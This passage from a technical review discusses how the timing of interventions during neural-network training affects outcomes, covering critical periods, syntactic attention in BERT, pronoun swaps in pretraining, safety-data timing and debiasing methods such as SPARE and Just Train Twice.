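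Achille and colleagues found a critical period with a constant learning rate as well as a falling one, and concluded that the fall could not be the cause. However, the constant rate was only 0.001, which adds up to 0.16 over 160 epochs. Both results are consistent with Pawlak's explanation that a network cannot recover if its learning rate stays too low.

Training for more epochs cannot always make up for a low learning rate. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network from random weights of different sizes. With plain SGD and a starting learning rate of 0.001, every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. With a learning rate of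 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the training images, the gap vanished within 200 epochs.

"Permanent" damage in these experiments therefore means damage that one training schedule does not repair. The distinction matters less to someone who cannot change the schedule, or for whom large changes to the network's weights would erase other things it has learned. When Pawlak blurred the images of only some classes, the finished networks often mistook images from the other classes for members of the blurred ones. Pawlak found that changing the learning rate had less effect on these errors, and that they were harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed high.

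People find a new language harder to learn after early childhood, but language models do not seem to have a critical period of this kind. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) varied when models first saw a second language, and found no such effect when they delayed it. They could create one by adding a penalty partway through training that made the models less able to change. Learning a first language does not by itself prevent a model from learning a second later, perhaps because much of what it learns from the first is useful for the second. Training on blurred images, by contrast, teaches a network to ignore details it will later need.

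Some researchers use "critical period" more broadly, to mean the part of training when a technique helps most. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, estimated when this period ended and then stopped using resource-intensive techniques such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. This cut training time by up to 60% without reducing performance.

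### Tiny changes to the weights

Even a harmless disturbance can change where training ends up. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image networks from the same starting weights and with the same random choices. At one point in training, they changed one network's weights by a tiny amount (10⁻⁷), and later compared the two networks.

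One comparison was the share of test images on which the two networks disagreed. Another was the loss barrier between their weights, θ and θ′:

barrier = highest loss on the straight line from θ to θ′ − average of the losses at θ and θ′

If two networks each have a loss of 0.3, but a network with weights halfway between theirs has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is at least 1.7. A barrier near zero suggests that the two networks have learned versions of the same solution.

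In VGG-16, a 16-layer network, a tiny change before about step 2,500 led to a high barrier and many disagreements later in training. The same change after that step had far less effect. In a 20-layer ResNet, this boundary came between about steps 100 and 500. A high barrier does not mean that either of the networks being compared is worse, since they can make different mistakes and have the same accuracy. This early sensitivity is therefore different from the lasting damage caused by blurred images.

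The tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example would affect the output for another, changed quickly before roughly the same boundary and more slowly afterwards. The distance (one minus the cosine) from the kernel at each of steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 to later kernels rose at first and then levelled off. The kernel kept changing, but its direction stayed within a narrow range, which Zhou and colleagues call a cone.

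Later changes to the kernel were still useful. Zhou and colleagues switched some networks to a linear approximation of training, which keeps the kernel fixed. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, even after step 2,000. The networks had therefore not entered the lazy regime, even though tiny disturbances no longer changed the course of training much. All these tests used small photographs, and Zhou and colleagues offer no theory of what sets the boundary.

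### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suppressed one known internal structure in the language model BERT for different lengths of time, whereas the experiments above altered inputs or weights without targeting a particular feature. BERT is a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides.

Transformers contain attention heads, which determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. In trained BERT models, some heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by linking an adjective to its noun. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by counting how often the heads' strongest links correctly identified a word's grammatical partner.

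This score jumped within a short window. In every run, the loss also fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The syntactic score rose at the start of this fall and then levelled off. Slightly later, performance on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one, also began to rise sharply. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with continuous scores.

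The order suggests that the model needs the structure for grammar, but an earlier change need not cause a later one. In fact, across runs with different random seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ · (total attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs at step 100,000. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the models received extra training before testing.

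| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the sharp rise in grammatical ability and lowered the final BLiMP score. This is stronger evidence that the structure contributes to grammatical ability than the order of events is. But the penalty used to suppress it also made the model worse at predicting words in general, which may explain part of the drop in grammatical ability. The suppressed model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had found other ways to handle some of the grammar.

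Rewarding syntactic attention helped early in training but worsened the loss and the GLUE score later. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with other useful ways of predicting words. In models where it was suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at around step 6,000, well before it did in ordinary training. They attribute this earlier fall to an alternative strategy.

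Brief suppression produced a small but statistically significant improvement in loss of 0.02, while the differences on GLUE and BLiMP were not significant. Chen and colleagues chose to suppress for 3,000 steps because that gave the lowest test loss of the durations they tried, which favours this setting in the comparison. The improvement in loss was no longer significant after longer training.

Models did worst on every measure when the suppression ended while the alternative strategy was forming. When it ended before that strategy appeared, syntactic attention could still form, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. When it ended long afterwards, the usual jump never occurred, but the damage to the model was limited. The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues tested each model exactly 50,000 steps after the suppression ended, so it does not just reflect how long each model had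 to recover.

### Swapping pronouns during pre-training

Most of the rise in a language model's stereotype scores comes early in pre-training, but data near the end can still change them. Biderman and colleagues tested this in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They restarted each model from a checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the run, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

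The effect was measured with sentences from WinoBias, a test that links pronouns to occupations. The model reads about two people, such as a mover and a librarian, and chooses "him" or "her" to refer to one of them. The score is the share of cases in which it chooses the stereotyped pronoun.

The swap lowered this score at every model size. The largest model's score fell below 50%, meaning it now chose the opposite pronoun more often than the stereotyped one. The share of stereotyped choices on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which started with more bias. Biderman and colleagues plotted these effects but didn't give exact figures in the text. Performance on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, barely changed.

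The learning rate was by then close to its minimum, a tenth of its peak, so a late change in the data can affect behaviour even when the weights move slowly. The result is weaker evidence that the model lost its associations between gender and occupation, because part of the fall could come from a general preference for feminine pronouns, which had replaced the masculine ones in the recent text. If half the test items have a female stereotype, a model that always chooses "her" scores 50%.

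In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more targeted swap much earlier in training. They chose occupations for which OLMo 2 models interpreted pronouns better when they matched the stereotype. In documents mentioning those occupations, they changed the pronouns to the gender that didn't match the stereotype. They used separate runs for stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations, so a general shift towards "her" cannot explain both results.

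The swap covered steps 5,500 to 6,000 in the model with 1 billion weights and steps 2,000 to 2,150 in the model with 7 billion. In both models, it narrowed the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and unexpected pronouns for both sets of jobs. The smaller model started with more bias and improved more. Repeating the same steps on identical data gave slightly different results, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to noise from dividing the work among many processors. They therefore ran each condition three times.

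Together, the two studies show that recent text affects gender bias both early and late in pre-training. They do not show whether early or late changes to the text have the more lasting effect, because both tested the models as soon as the altered text ended. To compare them directly, researchers could swap the same number of pronouns early in one run and late in another, then train both models on the same unaltered text before testing them.

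### Starting safety data early or late

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came closer to comparing different times. They trained language models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. Three models were given safety-related data, one from the start, one after 20% of training and one after 60%. The two later starters were trained only on text rated as safe until that data was added, and a fourth model was trained only on such text.

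The added data came from harmful web text. Some passages were rewritten to keep the factual content and explain the danger, while others became conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version of the experiment, a special tag also marked harmful passages in the data. This tag made possible a safety-aware search, which discards possible continuations when the model gives the tag a high probability. Sam and colleagues compared this search with ordinary decoding, which samples each token from the model's ten most likely options.

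| Measure | Start times with the best results |
|---|---|
| Linear separation of safe and harmful text | 0% |
| Safety under ordinary decoding, after pre-training | 20% or 60% |
| Safety under ordinary decoding, after assistant training | 20% or 60% |
| Safety under ordinary decoding, after further training on mathematics | About 20% |
| Safety under safety-aware search, on standard tests | 0% |

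They trained linear probes on the final layer's activations to tell safe from harmful web text. Earlier starts made the two easier to separate, but the effect was small without the tags. The model with the clearest internal distinction was not the safest under ordinary decoding. It did best when the search used the tag directly, which lets the model's own estimate of harm influence the output.

Even with the search, the earliest start was not always best. Starting after 20% or 60% gave more protection against prompts optimised to defeat the model's safeguards, while under ordinary decoding the start time made no noticeable difference. The early start did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% when starting at 0%, 36.7% at 20% and 35.6% at 60%.

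Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns safety rules. However, the models that started on safety data later also saw less of it. The mixture containing this data covered all 600 billion tokens in the first model, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. The study therefore cannot separate the effects of timing and quantity.

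They point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of altered data, and conclude that timing matters as well as quantity. The result rules out the explanation that more altered data is always better, but a moderate amount might still work best regardless of when it is introduced. The reported margins of error for ordinary decoding come from sampling each model's answers several times, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the models were trained again. A clearer test would put the same number of altered tokens early, in the middle or late in training, and repeat each schedule with several random seeds.

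## How can the timing of a change be used to debias a network?

A bird classifier that has learned the background but not yet the bird gets ducks on ponds right and ducks in meadows wrong. Its errors therefore identify the images with misleading backgrounds. A second network can then train with more weight on those images, even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

### Learning from an early network's mistakes

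In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) first tested when this idea applies. They trained networks on coloured digits in which the digit and the colour matched in 99% of images. Networks trained to recognise the digit were only 50% accurate on test images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96% after training on unbiased images. Networks trained to recognise the colour lost almost no accuracy, although the digit predicted the colour just as well. The correlation therefore reduced accuracy only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the target. In those cases, the loss on images that fitted the shortcut quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

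Their method trains two networks side by side. The first should learn the shortcut, so it uses the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The slope of this loss is p^q times the slope of the ordinary one. With q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence and an example with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network uses the ordinary loss, but weights each example by

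W = L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

where L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' ordinary losses on that example. Suppose the second network is still undecided, with L₂ = 0.69. A duck on a pond that the first network classifies with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01. A duck in a meadow with p = 0.05 gets 0.81. When the colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, the method raised accuracy on unbiased images from 35% to 63%.

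*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the procedure by training an ordinary network for T epochs, listing the training examples it gets wrong, and then training a second network that sees each listed example several times per epoch. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%. Group DRO, which focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss, reached 91.4% but needs a group label for every training image.

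On Waterbirds, the method worked well with T between 40 and 60 epochs and worse outside that range. A network that trains for too long also fits the exceptions, which leaves few errors to list. Liu and colleagues chose T and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. For *Learning from Failure*, it fell from 78.0% to 44.1%. Both methods can train without group labels, but they need some to choose their settings, including the stopping time. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, while about 60 gave a worst-group accuracy of only 76.0%.

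Updating the list while the second network was training did not reliably help. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 epochs and 88.6% with an update every 50. One possible reason is that the second network's errors are less informative about the shortcut once it has begun to rely on the bird.

### Clustering the outputs after one or two epochs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, calculated how early the groups become distinguishable. They studied a wide two-layer network with squared error, which behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Each input is the sum of a core vector v_c, a shortcut vector v_s at right angles to it, and noise. The contributions of the two features to the score then grow in proportion to the number of steps t:

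core: k · t · |v_c|² · n_c / n

shortcut: k · t · |v_s|² · (n_same − n_other) / n

Here k is a constant, n is the number of training examples, and n_c is the number in the class. The last two counts are the numbers of examples with this shortcut in the same class and in the other class.

In a dataset of 1,000 waterbirds, 950 on water and 50 on land, and 1,000 landbirds with the opposite split, the fraction for the core feature is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, and the fraction for the shortcut is (950 − 50)/2,000 = 0.45. If |v_c|² is 1 and |v_s|² is 4, the contributions are 0.5 and 1.8, in units of k · t. A waterbird on water then scores 2.3, and a waterbird on land scores −1.3. The gap between these scores widens with every step, so the two groups form separate clusters unless the noise is too large.

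A second theorem applies slightly later, once the network has fitted the linear part of the task. Let R be a feature's noise divided by its size. If the exceptions are few enough, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R_shortcut / R_core to the score of a majority example, on a scale where the label is 1. If R_shortcut is a tenth of R_core, this bound is about 0.14.

These theorems cover only features that a linear model can detect, but the approach can work more widely. Qiu and colleagues found that both *Just Train Twice* and Yang and colleagues' method identified the exceptions when the shortcut was much easier to learn than the core feature and reliance on the shortcut peaked early.

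Yang and colleagues call their method SPARE, for "separate early and resample". It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network for the first epoch or two.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's outputs, and choose the number of clusters that separates them best.
3. Give each example a weight of 1 divided by the size of its cluster, raise the weight to a power λ, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
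4. Train with batches drawn according to these probabilities.

For the waterbirds, perfect clustering gives each image of a waterbird on water a weight of 1/950 and each image of one on land a weight of 1/50. With λ = 1, half of the draws come from each cluster, so 100 draws contain on average 50 waterbirds on land instead of 5. Each image of a waterbird on land is then drawn 19 times as often as each image of one on water. Waterbirds on land make up 95% of the draws with λ = 2 and 19% with λ = ½. SPARE sets λ based on how clearly the clusters separate.

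Errors in the first stage weaken the correction. Suppose the small cluster contains 60 majority images and 40 of the 50 minority images. With λ = 1, minority images make up only 21% of the draws. If *Just Train Twice* had the same 100 images on its error list, repeating them could never raise the minority's share above 40%. Repeating them 20 times would also lengthen an epoch from 1,000 images to 2,900, whereas SPARE changes the odds of drawing each image without adding any.

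The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent from Yang and colleagues' comparison. In CelebA, the label here is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In UrbanCars, which contains urban and country cars, the two shortcuts are the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a fire hydrant.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 62.6 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
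| *Learning from Failure* | Validation set | 78.0 | 77.2 | 34.0 |
| *Just Train Twice* | Validation set | 83.1 | 81.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | Validation set, to choose the epoch | 91.6 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Part of the training set | 90.4 | 80.1 | 44.5 |
| Group DRO | Whole training set | 89.9 | 88.9 | 75.2 |

Ordinary training reaches 62.6% on Waterbirds here but reached 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so small differences between papers mean little. The UrbanCars figures for the other methods also come from an earlier benchmark rather than new runs. But SPARE's lead over *Just Train Twice* on UrbanCars is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

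Results on UrbanCars also show how sensitive debiasing can be to the choice of epoch. When *Just Train Twice* took its error list from epoch 1, accuracy fell by 8 points on images with a misleading background and by 13 on images with a misleading object. With the list from epoch 2, the drops were 23 and 5 points. One extra epoch therefore changed which shortcut the method corrected. SPARE's drops were 5 and 3 points, respectively.

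The closest test of whether early information is better is a comparison with GEORGE, which clusters representations at the end of training. With Group DRO as the second stage for both methods, SPARE's groups gave 87.6% on Waterbirds and GEORGE's gave 76.2%. This favours early clustering, but SPARE also clusters outputs rather than representations, so timing is not the only difference.

The networks in the table had already trained on ImageNet, and their shortcuts became visible within two epochs. For a network trained from scratch on part of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues inspected the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. By epoch 8, the clusters showed that the network associated green leaves with insects. After resampling, accuracy on the minority of frog images that the network often mistook for insects rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. Choosing the epoch in this case required someone to look at the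 images, but no group labels.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for early losses to separate the groups:

β_shortcut · (2α − 1) > β_core

where β is the strength of a feature and α is the share of examples that fit the shortcut. With α = 0.95, the shortcut has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. They also point out that an early loss mixes two kinds of difficulty, since a perfectly ordinary bird looks hard if its background is unusual. Their method therefore trains one network on the shortcut and a second on what the first cannot explain, and scores each image separately for the two. An ordinary network trained on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected this way improved its worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

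### Stopping before a bias grows

If an unwanted preference grows late in training, one can keep a checkpoint from before it grew. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. For each WinoBias sentence, they asked the model for the gender of one of the two people, with the options "male", "female" and "not specified".

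Their measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence by parts, compares the model's probability for the correct answer, p, with the ideal value of 1. With m = (1 + p)/2, it is

½ · [ log(1/m) + p · log(p/m) ]

averaged over the prompts. The result is 0 when p = 1 and grows as p falls. The gap between its average for prompts where "male" is correct and its average where "female" is correct measures unfairness. Stopping at about step 80,000 of 143,000 reduced this gap from 0.73 to 0.05, or by 92.5%, in exchange for a 1.7% decrease in accuracy on LAMBADA.

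The absolute size of the improvement is unclear. The printed formula never exceeds 0.5 with base-2 logarithms or 0.35 with natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.73 must be on some other scale. A small gap also doesn't require good answers, since a model that gave each option a probability of one third on every prompt would have a gap of zero. Part of the later gap arose because the model's confidence grew more for "male" than for "female".

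The gain did not last in this run, because the gap opened after step 80,000 as the model continued training on the same data. Resuming training from that checkpoint would probably bring the gap back unless the data were changed. Patel and colleagues say that early stopping works around the bias without removing it. They chose the stopping point after seeing the whole run, and their five repetitions varied only the order of the answer options, so another run might need a different stopping time.

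Step 80,000 would also be too late for the stereotypes that a model learns early in pre-training. For image and text classifiers with known groups, early stopping can usefully supplement another method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests its method against an early-stopped version of Group DRO, which it describes as the most competitive variant.

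### Retraining only the readout

Last-layer retraining, which worked on Waterbirds, refits only the readout, using data in which the shortcut does not help. Its success elsewhere depends on how the representation encodes the core feature. Let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let g be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background.

If the representation is h = (b, 3g), a readout with weights (1, 1) gives b + 3g, so its prediction follows the background, g. In balanced data, the background doesn't predict the label, so retraining the readout moves its weights towards (1, 0), and the network classifies all four groups correctly.

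Suppose the representation has a single activation, h = b + 3g. For waterbirds, h is 4 on water and −2 on land, while for landbirds it is 2 on water and −4 on land. The four values are different, so the representation still encodes the bird. But the bird is not linearly readable, because no cut-off separates 4 and −2 from 2 and −4. A new readout therefore cannot fix this. If h = 3g instead, the representation contains no information about the bird, and training has to change the earlier layers.

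The first case fits the pretrained Waterbirds networks, where last-layer retraining did about as well as SPARE. On UrbanCars, last-layer retraining reached only 44.5%, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether the core feature was missing, hard to read linearly, or outweighed by one of the two shortcuts.

The data used to fit the new readout matter as much as the representation. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted readouts on seven frozen representations, from raw pixels to large pretrained networks, using CIFAR-10 photographs with textures laid over them. They then tested the readouts on images in which the texture indicated the wrong class. With the same representations, average accuracy was 57% when the texture had matched the class at chance level during fitting, 45% when it had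 matched 75% of the time, and 11% when it had always matched.

Balancing the data usually requires group labels, but far fewer than Group DRO needs. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) trains the features on one part of the training set and retrains the classifier on the other. The method adds only one setting, the size of the split. It compared well with *Just Train Twice* and Group DRO, both when all training images had group labels and when only the validation set did.

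### Changing early inputs or restraining easy features

Another approach hides the shortcut at the start so that the network learns the core feature first. In *Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks*, Cheon and Paik (2025) began with grey, blurred images and gradually restored colour and detail, much as an infant's vision develops. They report that this clearly improved accuracy on coloured digits and artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images that conflicted with the shortcut, though their abstract gives no figures.

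Park and colleagues found that degrading the images did not help if the shortcut remained visible. When they trained networks from the start on degraded CIFAR-10 images whose textures still predicted the class perfectly, accuracy on conflicting images was 0%. It was 30.5% when the images were undegraded and the textures matched the class only at chance level. The two studies are compatible if degradation helps only when it hides the shortcut more than the core feature. Turning a coloured digit grey removes the colour and leaves the shape, but blurring a patterned photograph can leave the pattern recognisable.

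The benefit of a clean start can also disappear quickly. After one epoch of further training on images with strongly predictive textures, the 30.5% fell to 4.7%, and after 48 epochs it was zero. Starting with random textures had a much larger effect in a simpler task with four shapes and four textures, where it raised accuracy on conflicting images from 6% to 81%. Early protection can therefore carry over into biased training, but not reliably. Hiding detail can also reduce final accuracy. Pawlak found that stronger early pixelation, noise or blur led to larger losses under the usual learning-rate schedule.

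Other methods suppress the features that a network learns easily, without changing the images. The feature sieve, which Rishabh Tiwari and Pradeep Shenoy introduced in 2023, attaches a small extra classifier to an early layer. It repeatedly trains this classifier to predict the label and then changes the layers below so that the classifier no longer can. This erases features simple enough for an early layer to compute, so the later layers have to use others. The method assumes that the easy feature is the shortcut, so it could also erase an easy core feature.

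*DeNetDM* (2024) instead combines the predictions of a deep branch and a shallow one, so that the deep branch can learn the easy feature and the shallow branch the harder one. In tests on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in all but 1% of images, colour quickly became readable in both branches, and the deep branch came to rely on it. Since colour then explained most labels, the remaining errors pushed the shallow branch to learn the digits. After training, the shallow branch is used.

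### Recent comparisons and group labels

Recent work has not clearly ranked these families. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with methods based on explanations of a network's decisions, using small datasets with very few exceptions to the shortcut, even in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds edited copies of training images to break the link between shortcut and label. To make the comparison fair, Delzer and Bender applied even Group DRO after ordinary training, so their results do not show whether an earlier intervention would have worked better.

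They also found that the scarcity of exceptions made the validation set unreliable for choosing settings. This is a particular problem for methods that use it to choose a stopping time. If a validation set has five ducks in meadows, one more correct answer raises the accuracy for that group by 20 percentage points, which could easily favour the wrong epoch.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts existing methods by the labels they need. Group DRO needs labels for the training data, *Just Train Twice* and last-layer retraining need them for the validation data, and GEORGE needs none. SPARE falls between the last two categories because it can choose among the first few epochs using either validation labels or a visual check. A stopping time fixed in advance would need no labels, but it could miss the moment when the shortcut dominates.

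Published scores rarely allow a comparison at equal compute. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its competitors' scores from the original papers where possible, as is common practice. Yang and colleagues do report that *Just Train Twice* takes five to six times as much compute as ordinary training, while SPARE takes about the same as ordinary training. These figures exclude tuning, the stage where choosing the stopping time takes the most compute.

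### During training or afterwards

In their 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers rely too much on fixing models after training. They point out that safety fine-tuning is brittle, because further training on harmless data can undo it and users can get around it by asking a question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Some repairs don't change the model at all. When the image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men as chief executives, OpenAI added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them.

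One proposal is for researchers to learn first to predict a property from early signals, then to intervene during training, and finally to design training that reliably produces the property. If a bias began to grow, developers could rebalance the data before the bias became established. But this requires knowledge that nobody yet has. For example, a developer might want an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they work in it. Setting the share of women in the training images to that rate does not produce the right share in the output, and Biderman and colleagues list how to achieve it as an open problem.

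They answer two objections. The first is that large experiments and later repairs are enough as long as systems keep improving. They reply that such repairs often fail to carry over to new models or larger scales. The second is that developers about to release a model cannot wait for a theory. They accept this objection, but say that work on training should supplement quick repairs rather than replace them.

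Repairing a network after training makes more sense when the network already encodes the core feature. ResNet-50, the image network in Yang and colleagues' comparison, has about 25 million weights, while a two-class readout on top of it has about 4,000. Retraining that readout gave 90.4% on Waterbirds, and SPARE gave 91.6%, a difference within the margin of error. If the original network is already trained, the repair takes far less computation. On UrbanCars, however, the repair reached 44.5% and SPARE 76.9%, a gap too large for the saved computation to justify. Some changes during training also take little computation. Swapping the pronouns in the last 7% of Pythia's text required only a small part of the run.

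*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares two models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, one with a penalty for unfair predictions and one without. Both had the same architecture, optimiser, data source and training budget. Averaged over ten real tasks, the penalised model became fairer very early in training and stayed fairer, but it lost some accuracy when the penalty was strong. The result supports debiasing during training, but it does not show that the early part mattered most, because the penalty applied throughout. The comparison also did not include a model debiased after training.

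### Acting when a transition is detected

The methods above act at times fixed in advance or chosen by trial and error. Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, use the network's own representation to choose the time. They train an ordinary network and average the last hidden layer's activations for each class. After each epoch, they measure how far the misclassified examples lie from the border of their correct class. A large distance suggests that the network is relying on something other than the class, probably a shortcut. They use the list of errors from the epoch with the largest average distance to train a second network. If that list perfectly separated 950 ordinary images from 50 exceptions, each exception would get 19 times the weight of an ordinary image, as in SPARE with λ = 1.

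On coloured digits with 1% exceptions, accuracy on unbiased images rose from 88.4% to 97.7%. Reweighting alone raised it to 95.5%, and removing information about the shortcut from the representation accounted for the remaining gain. With 0.1% exceptions, or 60 images, accuracy averaged 58.7% and varied by more than 20 points between runs. A lower learning rate raised the average to 72.6%, probably because the network passed through the critical moment more slowly.

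Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (*Say My Name*, 2024) use a simpler signal that needs only the network's outputs. For each misclassified example, they subtract the probability of the correct class from the probability of the class the network chose, and look for the moment when the average difference is largest. They use that moment to find images that reveal the shortcut and to describe it in words, but leave the correction to other methods.

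Neither rule can detect the peak as it happens, because a value is known to be the highest only after later values have been lower. A method that acts during the same run would need a measure that requires few or no group labels and a practical rule for when to act, for instance when the average distance has fallen 10% below its highest value so far. It would also need a response chosen in advance, such as drawing the exceptions 19 times as often, and a rule for when to end it. False alarms are a particular risk because unusual or mislabelled images can produce confident mistakes even without a shortcut.

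Such a method is worth using only if it beats a fixed schedule that uses the same total computation, including monitoring and tuning. Nahon and colleagues did not compare their chosen epoch with a fixed one. They trained their networks on coloured digits for 80 epochs, so a full detection run plus the final run takes 160 epochs. A fixed rule that used the errors after two epochs would take 82, leaving 78 for tuning, which is almost another complete run. In their example the peak came within the first epoch, so a rule that always used epoch 1 might have done just as well. None of the studies discussed here shows a triggered method beating a fixed schedule that uses the same amount of computation.

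A trigger could be more useful where the right moment is hard to guess. SPARE needed one or two epochs with pretrained networks and eight with a network trained from scratch, while *Just Train Twice* worked best on Waterbirds with 40 to 60 epochs. These differences reflect the training settings, what each method reads from the network, and when the shortcut forms, so a trigger tuned for one method may not suit another.
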